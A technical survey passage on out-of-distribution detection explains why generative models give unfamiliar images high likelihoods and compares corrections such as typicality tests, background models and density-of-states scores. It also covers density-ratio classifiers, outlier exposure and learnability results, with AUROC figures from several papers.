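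Density models can give unfamiliar data a higher likelihood partly because they learn distinctions that may not matter to the user. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the data and each cat breed 5%. A model that learns the frequency of every breed would rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, although both are equally familiar to someone who wants to detect other animals.

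### Why the paradox is rare in tables

Most of this evidence comes from images. Kim and colleagues evaluated a normalizing flow on 47 tabular datasets, in which each example is a row of separate measurements. They trained it on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half together with the anomalies. Using its likelihood to detect anomalies gave an average AUROC of 0.858, higher than any of 13 other detectors.

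The flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, *yeast*, where it was 0.465. Eight of the other detectors also scored below 0.5 there, so the dataset may simply be hard. Kim and colleagues count a result as paradoxical only if most of the other detectors beat the flow and each of those does so by a substantial margin. None of the 47 datasets met this condition, but a single detector that beats the flow only slightly can prevent a result from counting. The low number of AUROCs below 0.5 is therefore more persuasive than the absence of paradoxical results.

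One of their explanations is that tables have fewer dimensions than images. Most of the datasets have fewer than 100 features, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. In the Gaussian example, halving a sample's values adds 0.375 nats per dimension to its log density. With 3,072 dimensions, the total gain is 29 times the standard deviation of the log density. With ten dimensions, the gain is only 3.75 nats, or less than two standard deviations.

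Another explanation is that the columns of a table are usually less closely related than neighbouring pixels, so a flow has fewer general patterns to use. Kim and colleagues measured this roughly by dividing each dataset's intrinsic dimension by its number of features. The ratio was at most 2% for four image datasets and between 39% and 81% for four tabular ones.

One experiment tested the effect of dimension by reducing images to smaller sets of statistically independent components and training flows on those. For flows trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for detecting SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. For flows trained on CelebA, it rose from 0.12 to 0.47. Reducing the dimension therefore weakened the paradox, but even with 30 components, house numbers received a higher likelihood than familiar images more than half the time.

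## Corrections to likelihood scores

After the 2018 experiments, researchers tried to correct likelihood scores so that a detector built on a model trained on photographs would no longer classify images of house numbers as in-distribution. Most corrections keep the generative model and change how the detector score is computed from its output.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, shows that an ideal correction would score inputs by the density ratio q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is the density of familiar inputs and q(x) is the density of outside inputs. This score catches the most outside inputs at every rate of false alarms. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) uses the lemma to show that ranking inputs by low likelihood is optimal when q(x) is the same everywhere, because the ratio then depends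 only on p(x).

In pixel space, data with a uniform density are images of random noise, which likelihood detects almost perfectly. House numbers don't resemble noise, so a detector for them needs either some knowledge of q(x) or a sign of unfamiliarity other than low density.

### Typical likelihoods instead of high ones

The *typicality test* flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, apply it to a batch of M inputs:

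ε = | −(1/M) Σ_m ln p(x_m) − H |

H is the model's entropy, the average of −ln p(x) over the model's own samples. In practice they averaged over the training images instead, which worked better. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores for random batches of M held-out familiar images, so about 1% of familiar batches should raise a false alarm.

Batches help because the likelihoods of individual familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. Suppose that the log-likelihoods of familiar images have a standard deviation of 1 and those of unfamiliar images are higher by 1 on average. About a third of familiar images are then at least as far from the mean for familiar images as a typical unfamiliar image is. The average of 25 familiar images has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the average of 25 unfamiliar images would typically be five standard deviations above that mean.

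With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two SVHN house-number images and all batches of ten. With a Glow model trained on ImageNet, it flagged 2% of batches of two CIFAR-10 images, 20% of batches of ten and 74% of batches of 25. These figures assume that the whole batch comes from one source; a single out-of-distribution image in a batch of 25 would hardly change the average.

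The test needs no outside data, but it fails when unfamiliar images have the same average likelihood as familiar ones. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same likelihoods as faces. The photographs' average was closer to the training average than the new faces' average was, so no batch size would have helped. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes.

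The result can also depend on the model. With a variational autoencoder trained on images of clothing (FashionMNIST), the test flagged 99% of pairs of images from notMNIST, a dataset of letters. With a PixelCNN trained on the same clothing images, it flagged 1% of batches of 25 notMNIST images.

### An ensemble score that others could not reproduce

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, combined likelihood with ensemble disagreement. They trained five generative models separately and computed a score based on the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion:

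WAIC(x) = E_θ[ln p_θ(x)] − Var_θ[ln p_θ(x)]

The mean and variance are taken across the models, and a low value suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. The variance term penalises inputs whose likelihood varies between models, so it targets errors specific to individual models.

With five Glows trained on CIFAR-10, WAIC detected house numbers with a reported AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.075 for the likelihood of a single Glow. Choi and colleagues found this puzzling, because WAIC should not reject inputs whose likelihood is too high. When they fitted ensembles of Gaussians to samples from a Gaussian, WAIC was highest at the centre, just like likelihood. They suggested that the likelihoods of house numbers might be especially sensitive to how each model was trained. WAIC did not detect upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs (AUROC 0.504).

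Two later papers failed to reproduce the house-number result. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glows on CIFAR-10 and found that the WAIC scores of house numbers overlapped with those of the photographs or were higher. They tried the original paper's optimiser and early-stopping rule, but neither made a difference. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), Morningstar, Ham and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.143 for the same pair. Alexander Alemi co-wrote both this paper and the original.

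The formula may explain part of the conflict, because it subtracts a variance, in squared nats, from a mean log-likelihood, in nats. In the 2018 experiments, the average log-likelihood of house numbers was about 2,290 nats higher than that of CIFAR-10 photographs. If the five models agreed exactly on the photographs, a standard deviation of 48 nats among them on house numbers would cancel this gap. Those 48 nats are only about 0.02 bits per dimension, so small differences in training could reverse the result. If all five models have learned the same bias toward smooth images, the variance among them does not measure this shared error.

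### Dividing by a background model

In 2019 Jie Ren and colleagues proposed comparing the model with a second one that has learned only the general statistics of the images. The second model, the *background model*, learns from training images in which some pixels have random new values. The score is

LLR(x) = ln p(x) − ln p_b(x)

where p_b is the density under the background model, and a low value is suspicious. If the likelihood consists of one part due to the background and another due to the object, the subtraction should remove the first part. In terms of the density ratio, p_b takes the place of the unknown outside density q. The added knowledge is an assumption about which features of an image are background, and it depends on how many pixels the engineer chooses to alter.

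Joan Serrà and colleagues proposed a similar correction in the same year, using an ordinary image compressor. If L(x) is the length of the compressed image in bits, the detector score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

S(x) is also based on a density ratio. A compressor that needs L(x) bits for an image works like a model that assigns it a probability of 2^(−L(x)), so S(x) is the logarithm of 2^(−L(x)) / p(x). Using the compressor this way assumes that smooth images are common in the outside world.

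For example, suppose the compressor needs 6 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 4 for a house number. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 in the 2018 experiments needed 3.46 and 2.39. Subtracting the compressor's figures gives scores of −2.54 and −1.61, which correctly rank the house number as more suspicious. But for a model trained on house numbers, plain likelihood already gave the right order, and the same correction works against it by lowering the photograph's score by 2 bits more than the house number's.

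Morningstar and colleagues (2020), Kamkari and colleagues (2024), and Kim and Yoon (2026) tested these corrections on the same pair of datasets. In each cell below, the first AUROC is for a model trained on CIFAR-10 that has to detect house numbers, and the second is for the reverse.

| Score | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.064 / 0.990 | 0.063 / 0.987 | 0.026 / 0.997 |
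| Typicality, single images | 0.870 / 0.970 | – | 0.887 / 0.994 |
| WAIC | 0.143 / 0.802 | – | – |
| Background model | 0.064 / 0.819 | 0.299 / 0.302 | 0.851 / 0.964 |
| Compressed length | – | 0.835 / 0.771 | 0.794 / 0.991 |

On the hard direction, results for the background model range from 0.064 to 0.851, so they depend heavily on the implementation. In the 2020 test, its AUROCs for the CIFAR-10 model were within 0.001 of those for plain likelihood on all eight outside datasets, so it hardly changed the ranking. The fault may lie with that particular background model rather than the idea. Morningstar and colleagues suspect that the method suits autoregressive models better than the flows and autoencoders they used.

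Both corrections can also worsen scores that were good. For a flow trained on handwritten digits, Kim and Yoon found that the AUROC for detecting clothing fell from 0.979 to 0.341 with the compressor and to 0.087 with the background model. Kamkari and colleagues found no such collapse on that pair, but for a flow trained on house numbers, they found that the background model lowered the AUROC for detecting faces from 0.996 to 0.099. They note that researchers often leave out easy pairs, and suggest that these methods overfit the pairs on which likelihood fails.

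Neither correction helps much when familiar and unfamiliar images are about equally complex. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, correcting for compressed length changed the AUROC from 0.635 to 0.625 in the 2026 test, and from 0.391 to 0.479 in the 2024 test.

### Checking several properties of the same model

An image's total log-likelihood can look typical even if its parts do not. Suppose that, for faces, a flow trained on faces typically gives a log density of −4,000 nats for the transformed image and a volume term of 10,000 nats, each with a standard deviation of 100. If some unfamiliar photographs have values of −4,500 and 10,500, their total is also 6,000, but each part is five standard deviations from its typical value.

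*Density-of-states estimation* checks the parts separately. Morningstar and colleagues compute several statistics T_d(x) for every training image and estimate how often each value occurs. The detector score is

S(x) = −Σ_d ln q_d(T_d(x))

where q_d is the estimated density of statistic d among the training images. For Glow, the statistics were the log-likelihood and its two parts. A second version uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training values and does not assume that the statistics are independent.

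This method worked in the case where the typicality test had failed. For a Glow trained on faces, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 photographs was 0.861 with the formula above and 0.949 with the support vector machine, compared with 0.634 for typicality. The model therefore contained the information needed to detect these photographs, although Nalisnick and colleagues had seen a fundamental limitation of the likelihoods in this case. On the pair in the table above, the formula's AUROC was 0.973 in the hard direction and 0.988 in the easy one.

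The method needs no outside data or labels, only a choice of statistics. But with a model trained on CIFAR-10, it did little better than chance at detecting CIFAR-100 images (AUROC 0.57) or upside-down CIFAR-10 images (0.53).

Kamkari and colleagues chose a statistic based on their explanation of the paradox, in which simple images have a high density but occupy a region with few dimensions. Their *dual-threshold* rule accepts an input only if its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are both high enough. It flags x if

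ln p(x) < ψ_L or LID(x) < ψ_LID

where LID(x) is the estimated local dimension, and ψ_L and ψ_LID are the two thresholds.

For a flow, which turns numbers z into an image, the estimate is the number of independent directions in which a small change to z changes the image by more than a cutoff. For a diffusion model, the method adds a little noise to the image many times and records the directions in which the model would remove it. These directions point back towards the surface on which the data lie, so the number of independent directions equals the dimension of the whole image space minus that of the surface. The researchers set the cutoff using only training data.

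In the hard direction, the rule scored 0.936 with a flow and 0.944 with a diffusion model, while each model's likelihood scored about 0.06. The rule also kept the flow's score of 0.987 in the easy direction. It did much worse on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, scoring 0.655 with the flow and 0.648 with the diffusion model.

Kamkari and colleagues computed the AUROC in a way that favours their rule. The rule has two thresholds, so many combinations give the same rate of false alarms, and they used the combination that caught the most outside images in the test. An engineer without outside data could not make that choice. The resulting AUROC also cannot fall below that of plain likelihood, because the dimension threshold can be set so low that it never raises an alarm. The rule's good results on easy pairs are therefore less impressive than they look.

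### Following an image through noise

Diffusion models process an image at many levels of noise, which provides further signs of whether the image is unfamiliar. An early method, by Mark Graham and colleagues (2023), adds noise to the image, uses the model to remove it, and compares the result with the original, partly with a separate pretrained network that approximates human judgements of similarity. In tests by Kamkari and colleagues, this method scored 0.876 for detecting house numbers with a CIFAR-10 model, but 0.630 for CelebA. DiffPath, from 2024, instead measures how quickly an image changes and how sharply its path curves as the model moves it towards pure noise. According to Järve and colleagues, one model can do this for different training distributions without retraining.

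Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep several statistics from the whole process. For each noise level σ and each measure of difference m, they compute

φ_σ,m(x) = d_m(x_σ, D_σ(x_σ))

where x_σ is the noisy image and D_σ(x_σ) is the model's estimate of the clean one. The measures compare pixels, local structure, perceived similarity and texture. An isolation forest, a set of random decision trees fitted only to familiar images, combines all these values into one score.

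For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the method raised the average AUROC over five outside sets to 0.826, from 0.753 with a single reconstruction error. An ordinary classifier's maximum softmax probability also scored 0.826, and a distance measured in a classifier's features scored 0.842. The outside sets included mirrored photographs, which many users would not want to reject. On ImageNet, the method scored 0.740, compared with 0.653 for the best classifier-based score, but one of the outside sets there was ImageNet-O, whose images had already fooled a classifier.

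The main benefit is that the list of statistics can help identify the kind of shift. A small network trained on labelled examples of the outside datasets for ImageNet identified the right dataset 62% of the time using these statistics, compared with 34% using the scores of all the other detectors together. On CIFAR-10, both approaches reached about 71%. The method needs a separate pass through the model for each noise level, so Jaziri and colleagues compare its computation to that of a deep ensemble.

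They also extend Zhang and colleagues' proof that any single score misses some outside distribution, showing that a single score can also fail to tell two outside distributions apart. A list of statistics carries more information, but the isolation forest still reduces the list to one number before flagging an input.

### Density in a feature space

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are hard to separate because they contain similar photographs of different objects. None of the pixel-based scores in the 2020 comparison did better than 0.571 at detecting CIFAR-100. Järve and colleagues therefore modelled the features that a ResNet-18 classifier had learned for separating classes of labelled images.

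They trained a diffusion model on these features and used it like a normalizing flow. Starting from the features of an image, z(0), one can follow a path without randomness to a point z(T) in a Gaussian distribution. The log-likelihood is then

ln p_0(z(0)) = ln p_T(z(T)) + ∫ ∇·f(z(t), t) dt

The first term is the density of the end point, and the integral from 0 to T is the volume term for the movement f. The researchers tried both the full log-likelihood and the end-point density alone as scores. A third score uses the model's error in predicting added noise, given each of the classifier's five most likely classes.

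The table gives average AUROCs for near-OOD images, with some alternatives that use the same classifier.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, full log-likelihood | 0.873 | 0.762 | 0.522 |
| Diffusion, end-point density | 0.894 | 0.759 | 0.591 |
| Diffusion, error by class | 0.877 | 0.795 | 0.809 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.705 | 0.709 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.596 | 0.553 | 0.507 |
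| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.802 | 0.816 |
| Softmax, rescaled | 0.881 | 0.809 | 0.837 |

In detecting CIFAR-100 images with a CIFAR-10 classifier, the end-point density scored 0.885, the highest of the density methods described here. The distance to the nearest training examples, which needs no generative model, scored 0.897, but its FPR@95 was still 38%. Detecting CIFAR-10 images with a CIFAR-100 classifier is harder, and the full log-likelihood scored 0.731.

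With the features fixed, replacing a single Gaussian with a better density estimator raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.692 to 0.894, which suggests that better density estimation matters. However, a kernel density estimate and a nearest-neighbour score differ by 0.31 even though both rely on distances to training examples. The simple density estimators may have had poor settings, so the true benefit may be smaller.

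On ImageNet-200, the order reversed and the single Gaussian beat both diffusion likelihoods. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. The score based on the model's error by class performed much better, but it also uses the classifier's predictions.

### Better densities or added knowledge

Kim and Yoon provide the clearest test of what a pretrained network contributes. Their noise-only test, described in the previous section, was a variant of a method that keeps the image and adds the noise to it:

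x′ = x + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, ((1 − λ)α)² I)

Here λ is the image's highest similarity to any training image, measured with the features of a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. The constant α sets the overall strength of the noise.

With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the method reached an AUROC of 0.992 for house numbers and 0.983 for CelebA, on which the dual-threshold rule had failed. But the similarity λ alone scored slightly higher on both, and it matched or beat the full method on nine of the ten pairs of datasets. Kim and Yoon do not claim to improve on λ, and they present the method mainly as evidence about the role of entropy. They did not test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

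To test whether the flow added information, they replaced λ with random numbers that separated familiar from unfamiliar images only moderately (AUROC about 0.76). Combining these numbers with a flow trained on house numbers raised the AUROC to between 0.78 and 0.82, so the flow did add information. But the flow's likelihood alone had already scored at least 0.995 on the same three pairs, so combining it with the random numbers made a good detector much worse.

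The choice of α is a smaller concern. Kim and Yoon examined its effect on the same pairs they used for evaluation, but they used one value for all ten pairs, and results changed little for values between 0.3 and 0.5.

Better density estimation therefore accounts for little of the progress. Density of states and the dual-threshold rule improved detection of house numbers from about 0.06 to more than 0.93 without improving the generative model. They used information that is not apparent from the model's total likelihood. On similar photographs of different objects, the large improvement came with features learned from labelled images. A better density model may add to that improvement, but so far it has not beaten a simple distance in the same feature space.

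## How detectors trained on contrasting examples work

The ideal score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs is the density ratio q(x)/p(x), where q(x) is the density of out-of-distribution inputs and p(x) is the density of familiar ones. A model of the training data estimates only p(x). A trained detector also learns from examples of what it should catch, such as out-of-distribution inputs or inputs the predictor gets wrong. Its reliability depends on how well those examples represent the inputs it receives in use.

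### A classifier estimates the density ratio

Suppose half of a detector's training examples come from the familiar density p(x) and half from the outside density q(x). The detector is an ordinary classifier with the labels "inside" and "outside". By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x came from outside is

P(outside | x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a flexible enough classifier with unlimited data learns this probability. Its logit is then

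ln [P(outside | x) / P(inside | x)] = ln [q(x) / p(x)]

Density-ratio estimation becomes a classification problem, as *Your copula is a classifier in disguise* (2024) explains. If inside and outside examples are not equally common, every logit shifts by the same constant, which leaves the ranking of inputs and the AUROC unchanged. With 10% outside data, the shift is ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2.

The classifier learns the ratio between p(x) and q(x) without estimating either density separately. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that the ratio can be computed from the two densities but not the reverse, so the ratio is simpler to learn. According to *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025), even a very simple classifier, logistic regression, gives the right ratio when both distributions belong to the same exponential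 family, such as the normal distributions.

Unlike density, the ratio stays the same under an invertible change of coordinates y = f(x), because the factor that alters each density cancels:

q_Y(y) / p_Y(y) = q(x)|dx/dy| / (p(x)|dx/dy|) = q(x) / p(x)

In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) tested how changing coordinates affects the detectors physicists use to look for signs of new particles among ordinary collisions. In a toy example with two measurements per event, each measurement followed a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 0 for ordinary events or 1 for new ones. A normalizing flow and an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input) both detected the new events reasonably well. When the researchers replaced each measurement with its percentile among ordinary events, both methods failed.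 After another change of coordinates, y = tanh(x + 2), both methods ranked new events as more normal than ordinary ones. A trained classifier performed equally well in all three coordinate systems.

The classifier learned to separate ordinary events from a mixture containing 10% new events, so it did not need pure examples of new ones. If p is the density of ordinary events and q the density of new ones, the density ratio for this task is 0.9 + 0.1 q(x)/p(x), which ranks events in the same order as q(x)/p(x). The choice of coordinates can still matter a little in practice, because neural networks often train better on standardised inputs.

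### Two examples in one dimension

If the training data follow N(0,1), low density means a large |x|, wherever the outside data lie. The table compares the low-density score with the density ratio when the outside data follow N(2,1), as in Li and colleagues' example described earlier, and when they follow a narrow distribution around 0.

| Outside data | Log density ratio | AUROC of low density | AUROC of the ratio |
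|---|---|---|---|
| N(2,1) | 2x − 2 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Normal at 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 2.3 − 49.5x² | 0.06 | 0.94 |

When outside inputs follow N(2,1), the ratio ranks inputs by x. An outside value y ranks above a familiar value x when y − x is positive. This difference has mean 2 and variance 2, so it is positive with probability 0.921, which is the ratio's AUROC. The low-density score ranks y above x when y² > x², which means that y − x and y + x have the same sign. The two are independent, and each is positive with probability 0.921, so the score's AUROC is 0.921² + 0.079², or about 0.86.

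The low-density score loses accuracy because it flags both tails, including values such as −3 that are rare in the training data but far rarer in the outside data. At −3, the log ratio of outside density to training density is −8, so a detector trained on equal numbers of examples from both gives a probability of only 0.0003 that the value came from outside.

With the narrow distribution, outside data fall where the training density is highest, which is a one-dimensional version of the likelihood paradox. An outside value is closer to zero than a familiar one with probability (2/π) arctan 10, or about 0.94. The low-density score ranks such pairs in the wrong order, but the density ratio ranks them correctly. To learn this ratio, the detector needs x² as an input, because a logit that is linear in x cannot be high in the middle and low on both sides.

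These gains depend on training with outside data that resembles the outliers in the test data. If a detector is trained with outliers from N(2,1) and tested on outliers from N(−2,1), its AUROC is 0.08, while the low-density score still reaches 0.86.

### What a detector learns to predict

The labels "inside" and "outside" are easy to assign, because an engineer only has to know which collection an example came from. An error detector learns from outputs marked right or wrong, and marking them requires the correct answer for each one. For a system that acts in many steps, such as a robot, the label may be the success or failure of a whole task, so a single label doesn't show which step went wrong.

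Some detectors use only the predictor's final output, such as a class or a predicted temperature. Others use the full set of output probabilities or the features in the predictor's hidden layers. A detector can also be part of the predictor, as in ConfidNet, which adds a confidence output to an image classifier.

The best confidence score depends on what it needs to detect. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many scores on four image datasets. Simple scores based on the output probabilities were best at detecting misclassified familiar images. For images from outside the training distribution, the best scores varied with the type of network and the size of the shift. In convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes worked best for small shifts, while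 scores based on the geometry of the hidden features became more competitive for larger ones.

Predicting errors from a few outputs can be much easier than modelling all inputs. An engineer could divide the classifier's highest probability into ten ranges and count the errors in each. Dividing each of three variables into ten ranges gives 1,000 combinations, and doing the same for the 3,072 values of a small colour image gives 10^3072. Deep density models avoid treating each combination separately by making assumptions about images, but they still have to model textures, backgrounds and colours that may have nothing to do with the classifier's errors.

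Training these detectors requires labelled examples, and examples of errors are scarce. If 1,000 labelled outputs are spread evenly over the ten ranges, each range has 100. If the true error rate in one range is 10%, the estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. With a predictor that is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 labelled outputs include about 50 errors. With one that is wrong once in 1,000 cases, it takes about 50,000 labelled outputs to find 50 errors.

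The predictor's own training data are a poor source of errors for training a detector. The CIFAR-10 network that Guérin and colleagues examined was wrong about 25 times as often on test images as on training images. An engineer therefore has to set aside other labelled data, and may need new labels after retraining the predictor, because its errors can change.

A detector cannot recover information that its inputs leave out. Suppose the familiar data follow N(0,1) and the outside data N(2,1), but the detector receives only |x|. The best score is |x|, and the highest possible AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.86, however many examples the detector learns from. The same limit applies to a detector that uses a predictor's features. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) estimates density ratios from learned features, so the result is a ratio of feature densities and may miss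 differences between the original inputs.

### Why a predictor's features and doubts may miss outside data

Li and colleagues object more generally to OOD detectors that use a classifier trained only on familiar classes, as most do. Like MSP, every score based on such a classifier's probabilities measures doubt about the label. Scores based on its features measure whether the features it computes for an input are unusual. Neither kind of score estimates the probability that the input came from a different distribution. Li and colleagues argue that small changes to the scores cannot fix this, because training did not require the classifier to learn what distinguishes its classes from everything else.

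An "oracle" tests how well a network's features can distinguish familiar images from outside ones. It is a linear classifier trained on the features of both, whereas an ordinary detector has no outside examples. The features came from four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, and the outside images were wildlife photographs, textures and ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other classes. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not clearly separate familiar from outside images that were not in its training data. Results improved only slowly with much larger networks. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's AUROC stayed below 0.95 with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on images from the internet.

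A more flexible classifier might separate the images better than the oracle, which is linear and so limited to a flat boundary. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any method based on the same features. But the oracle did better than every ordinary score they tried on ImageNet-OOD, so the features contained useful information that those scores did not capture.

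Part of the difficulty is knowing which features to use. The Mahalanobis score measures an input's distance from the average features of each class, allowing for how the features vary together. Keeping only the feature directions most useful for detecting a given outside set raised the score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs, so an engineer without outside examples can't tell which directions to keep.

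Uncertainty scores can fail by flagging familiar images or by missing unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to separate these images from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6. ImageNet classifiers were also so confident about pictures of striped textures that every uncertainty score performed at about chance level. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks.

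These results are strong evidence against treating uncertainty as a measure of unfamiliarity, but they provide less evidence about its value for catching errors. A user may well want a warning about an ambiguous but familiar photograph if the classifier is likely to mislabel it.

### Teaching a classifier about outside data

*Outlier exposure*, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains the predictor itself to be unsure about outside examples. Its loss is

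L = E_in[−ln f_y(x)] + α E_out[−(1/K) Σ_k ln f_k(x′)]

Here f_k is the probability the network gives to class k, y is the correct class, K is the number of classes, and α sets the weight of the outside examples. The first term is the usual loss on familiar data. The second is lowest when the network gives all K classes the same probability. If the cat-and-dog classifier gives an aeroplane a 94% probability of being a cat, the second loss is 1.44. If it gives each class 50%, the loss falls to 0.69.

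Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way, with an outside set of other photographs. Detection improved for most of the collections with new classes, but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. The network also became less accurate on familiar images. Under covariate shifts, including photographs from other collections and images with noise, blur or fog, its accuracy was over 10% lower than with ordinary training. Training the network to be uncertain on a wide range of pictures apparently made it less able to handle changes it should have tolerated.

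Another approach adds an "unseen" class to the predictor and trains it on outside examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unseen class. It recognised bottles and cans as unseen, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that an unseen class works only when its training examples resemble the outside data the network receives in use. This requirement is often unrealistic in driving, for instance, where each new situation may be different.

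Two object types are a very narrow sample of possible outside data. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) used OpenImages, a large and varied photograph collection, as outside training data for CIFAR-10 and tested on seven other outside sets. The table gives each method's FPR@95.

| Method | OpenImages (used in training) | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Average of seven new sets |
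|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 63.7% | 47.9% | 60.4% | 53.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 3.5% | 9.6% | 54.1% | 15.2% |
| Inside/outside detector, separate network | 0.0% | 6.2% | 83.8% | 23.5% |
| Inside/outside detector, shared network | 0.04% | 4.7% | 77.5% | 19.6% |
| Unseen class, scored by its probability | 0.05% | 2.4% | 72.0% | 18.8% |
| Unseen class, scored by the top familiar class | 1.7% | 7.5% | 55.2% | 16.5% |

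Outside examples helped with many kinds of image that were not in the training data. But the detectors that were nearly perfect on OpenImages did worse than an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 images probably resemble CIFAR-10 more than OpenImages. If so, a detector using the density ratio for the training task would classify them as familiar.

### What these methods estimate in common

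Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that, with unlimited data and a perfect network, three methods would rank inputs by the same quantity, P(inside | x): an inside/outside detector, a classifier with an extra class for unseen inputs that is scored by that class's probability, and a method that trains the energy score on outside data. Flagging inputs with low likelihood amounts to the same ranking with random noise as the outside data, and the background-model correction amounts to it with altered training images.

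Outlier exposure adds information about the label. Its ideal probability for class k is

f_k(x) = P(inside | x) · P(k | x, inside) + P(outside | x) / K

Even ideal outlier exposure can give the same highest probability to a familiar input and to one that is probably unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier has two classes, cat and dog. A familiar photograph with a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog gets a highest probability of 0.6. Another input has only a 20% chance of being familiar, but would certainly be a cat if it were. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give each class a probability of 0.5 on unfamiliar inputs, so this input's highest probability is also 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. An ideal inside/outside detector would separate the two inputs, because it would give the first a probability of 1 of being familiar and the second a probability of 0.2.

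If the outside data in use match the outside data in training, P(inside | x) is the best possible score. If they differ, adding information about labels helps, because an input then also has to look like a clear example of some familiar class. In the table, scoring the unseen-class network by its top familiar class lowered the FPR@95 on CIFAR-100 from 72.0% to 55.2%, but raised it on house numbers from 2.4% to 7.5%. Having outside data mattered much more than the choice of method. Averaged over five combinations of datasets, outlier exposure, the unseen class and the shared detector all had an FPR@95 between 18% and 20%, compared with 61% for an ordinary classifier.

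In this comparison, outlier exposure hardly changed accuracy on familiar images, which was 95.06% compared with 95.16% for the ordinary classifier. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' result, perhaps because the two groups used different networks, outside photographs and ways of varying the training images. These accuracies are for unshifted images, so they don't address Li and colleagues' objection about covariate shifts. Training a separate output to detect outliers might reduce any loss of accuracy, because it doesn't directly train the class probabilities to be uncertain.

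### What familiar data alone can teach

Without representative outside data, a detector has to learn from familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when this is possible. They call detection learnable if, as familiar examples accumulate, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that its class of rules allows. The same algorithm has to do this for every pair of familiar and outside distributions under consideration.

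Overlap between the distributions generally makes this impossible. If a share π of the inputs in use come from outside, the rule with the fewest errors flags x when

π q(x) > (1 − π) p(x)

If familiar inputs follow N(0,1) and outside inputs follow N(2,1), the best threshold is x = 1 when half the inputs come from outside and about 3.3 when only 1% do. The threshold can't be determined from familiar examples alone, however many there are, because it depends on the share of outside inputs, π, and their density, q(x). Fang and colleagues also prove a version of this result for AUROC, which does not depend on π. The best ranking of inputs can still depend on q(x). For example, the best ranking for N(2,1) is the reverse of the one for N(−2,1).

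Detection can fail even when the distributions do not overlap, because outside data may lie in small gaps between the familiar examples. A learner trained only on those examples cannot distinguish a gap from a familiar region it has not sampled yet. For typical neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable for every non-overlapping pair of distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible CIFAR-sized images, so the theorem gives no practical assurance.

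More useful guarantees require further restrictions. Suppose the familiar data can come from only finitely many distributions. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each of these distributions, a single rule is nearly optimal both for the familiar data and for every outside distribution that might accompany it. Detection of far OOD inputs is also learnable under suitable conditions, but near OOD data may overlap with familiar data, making detection impossible to learn. Fang and colleagues conclude that no one should expect a detector that works everywhere.

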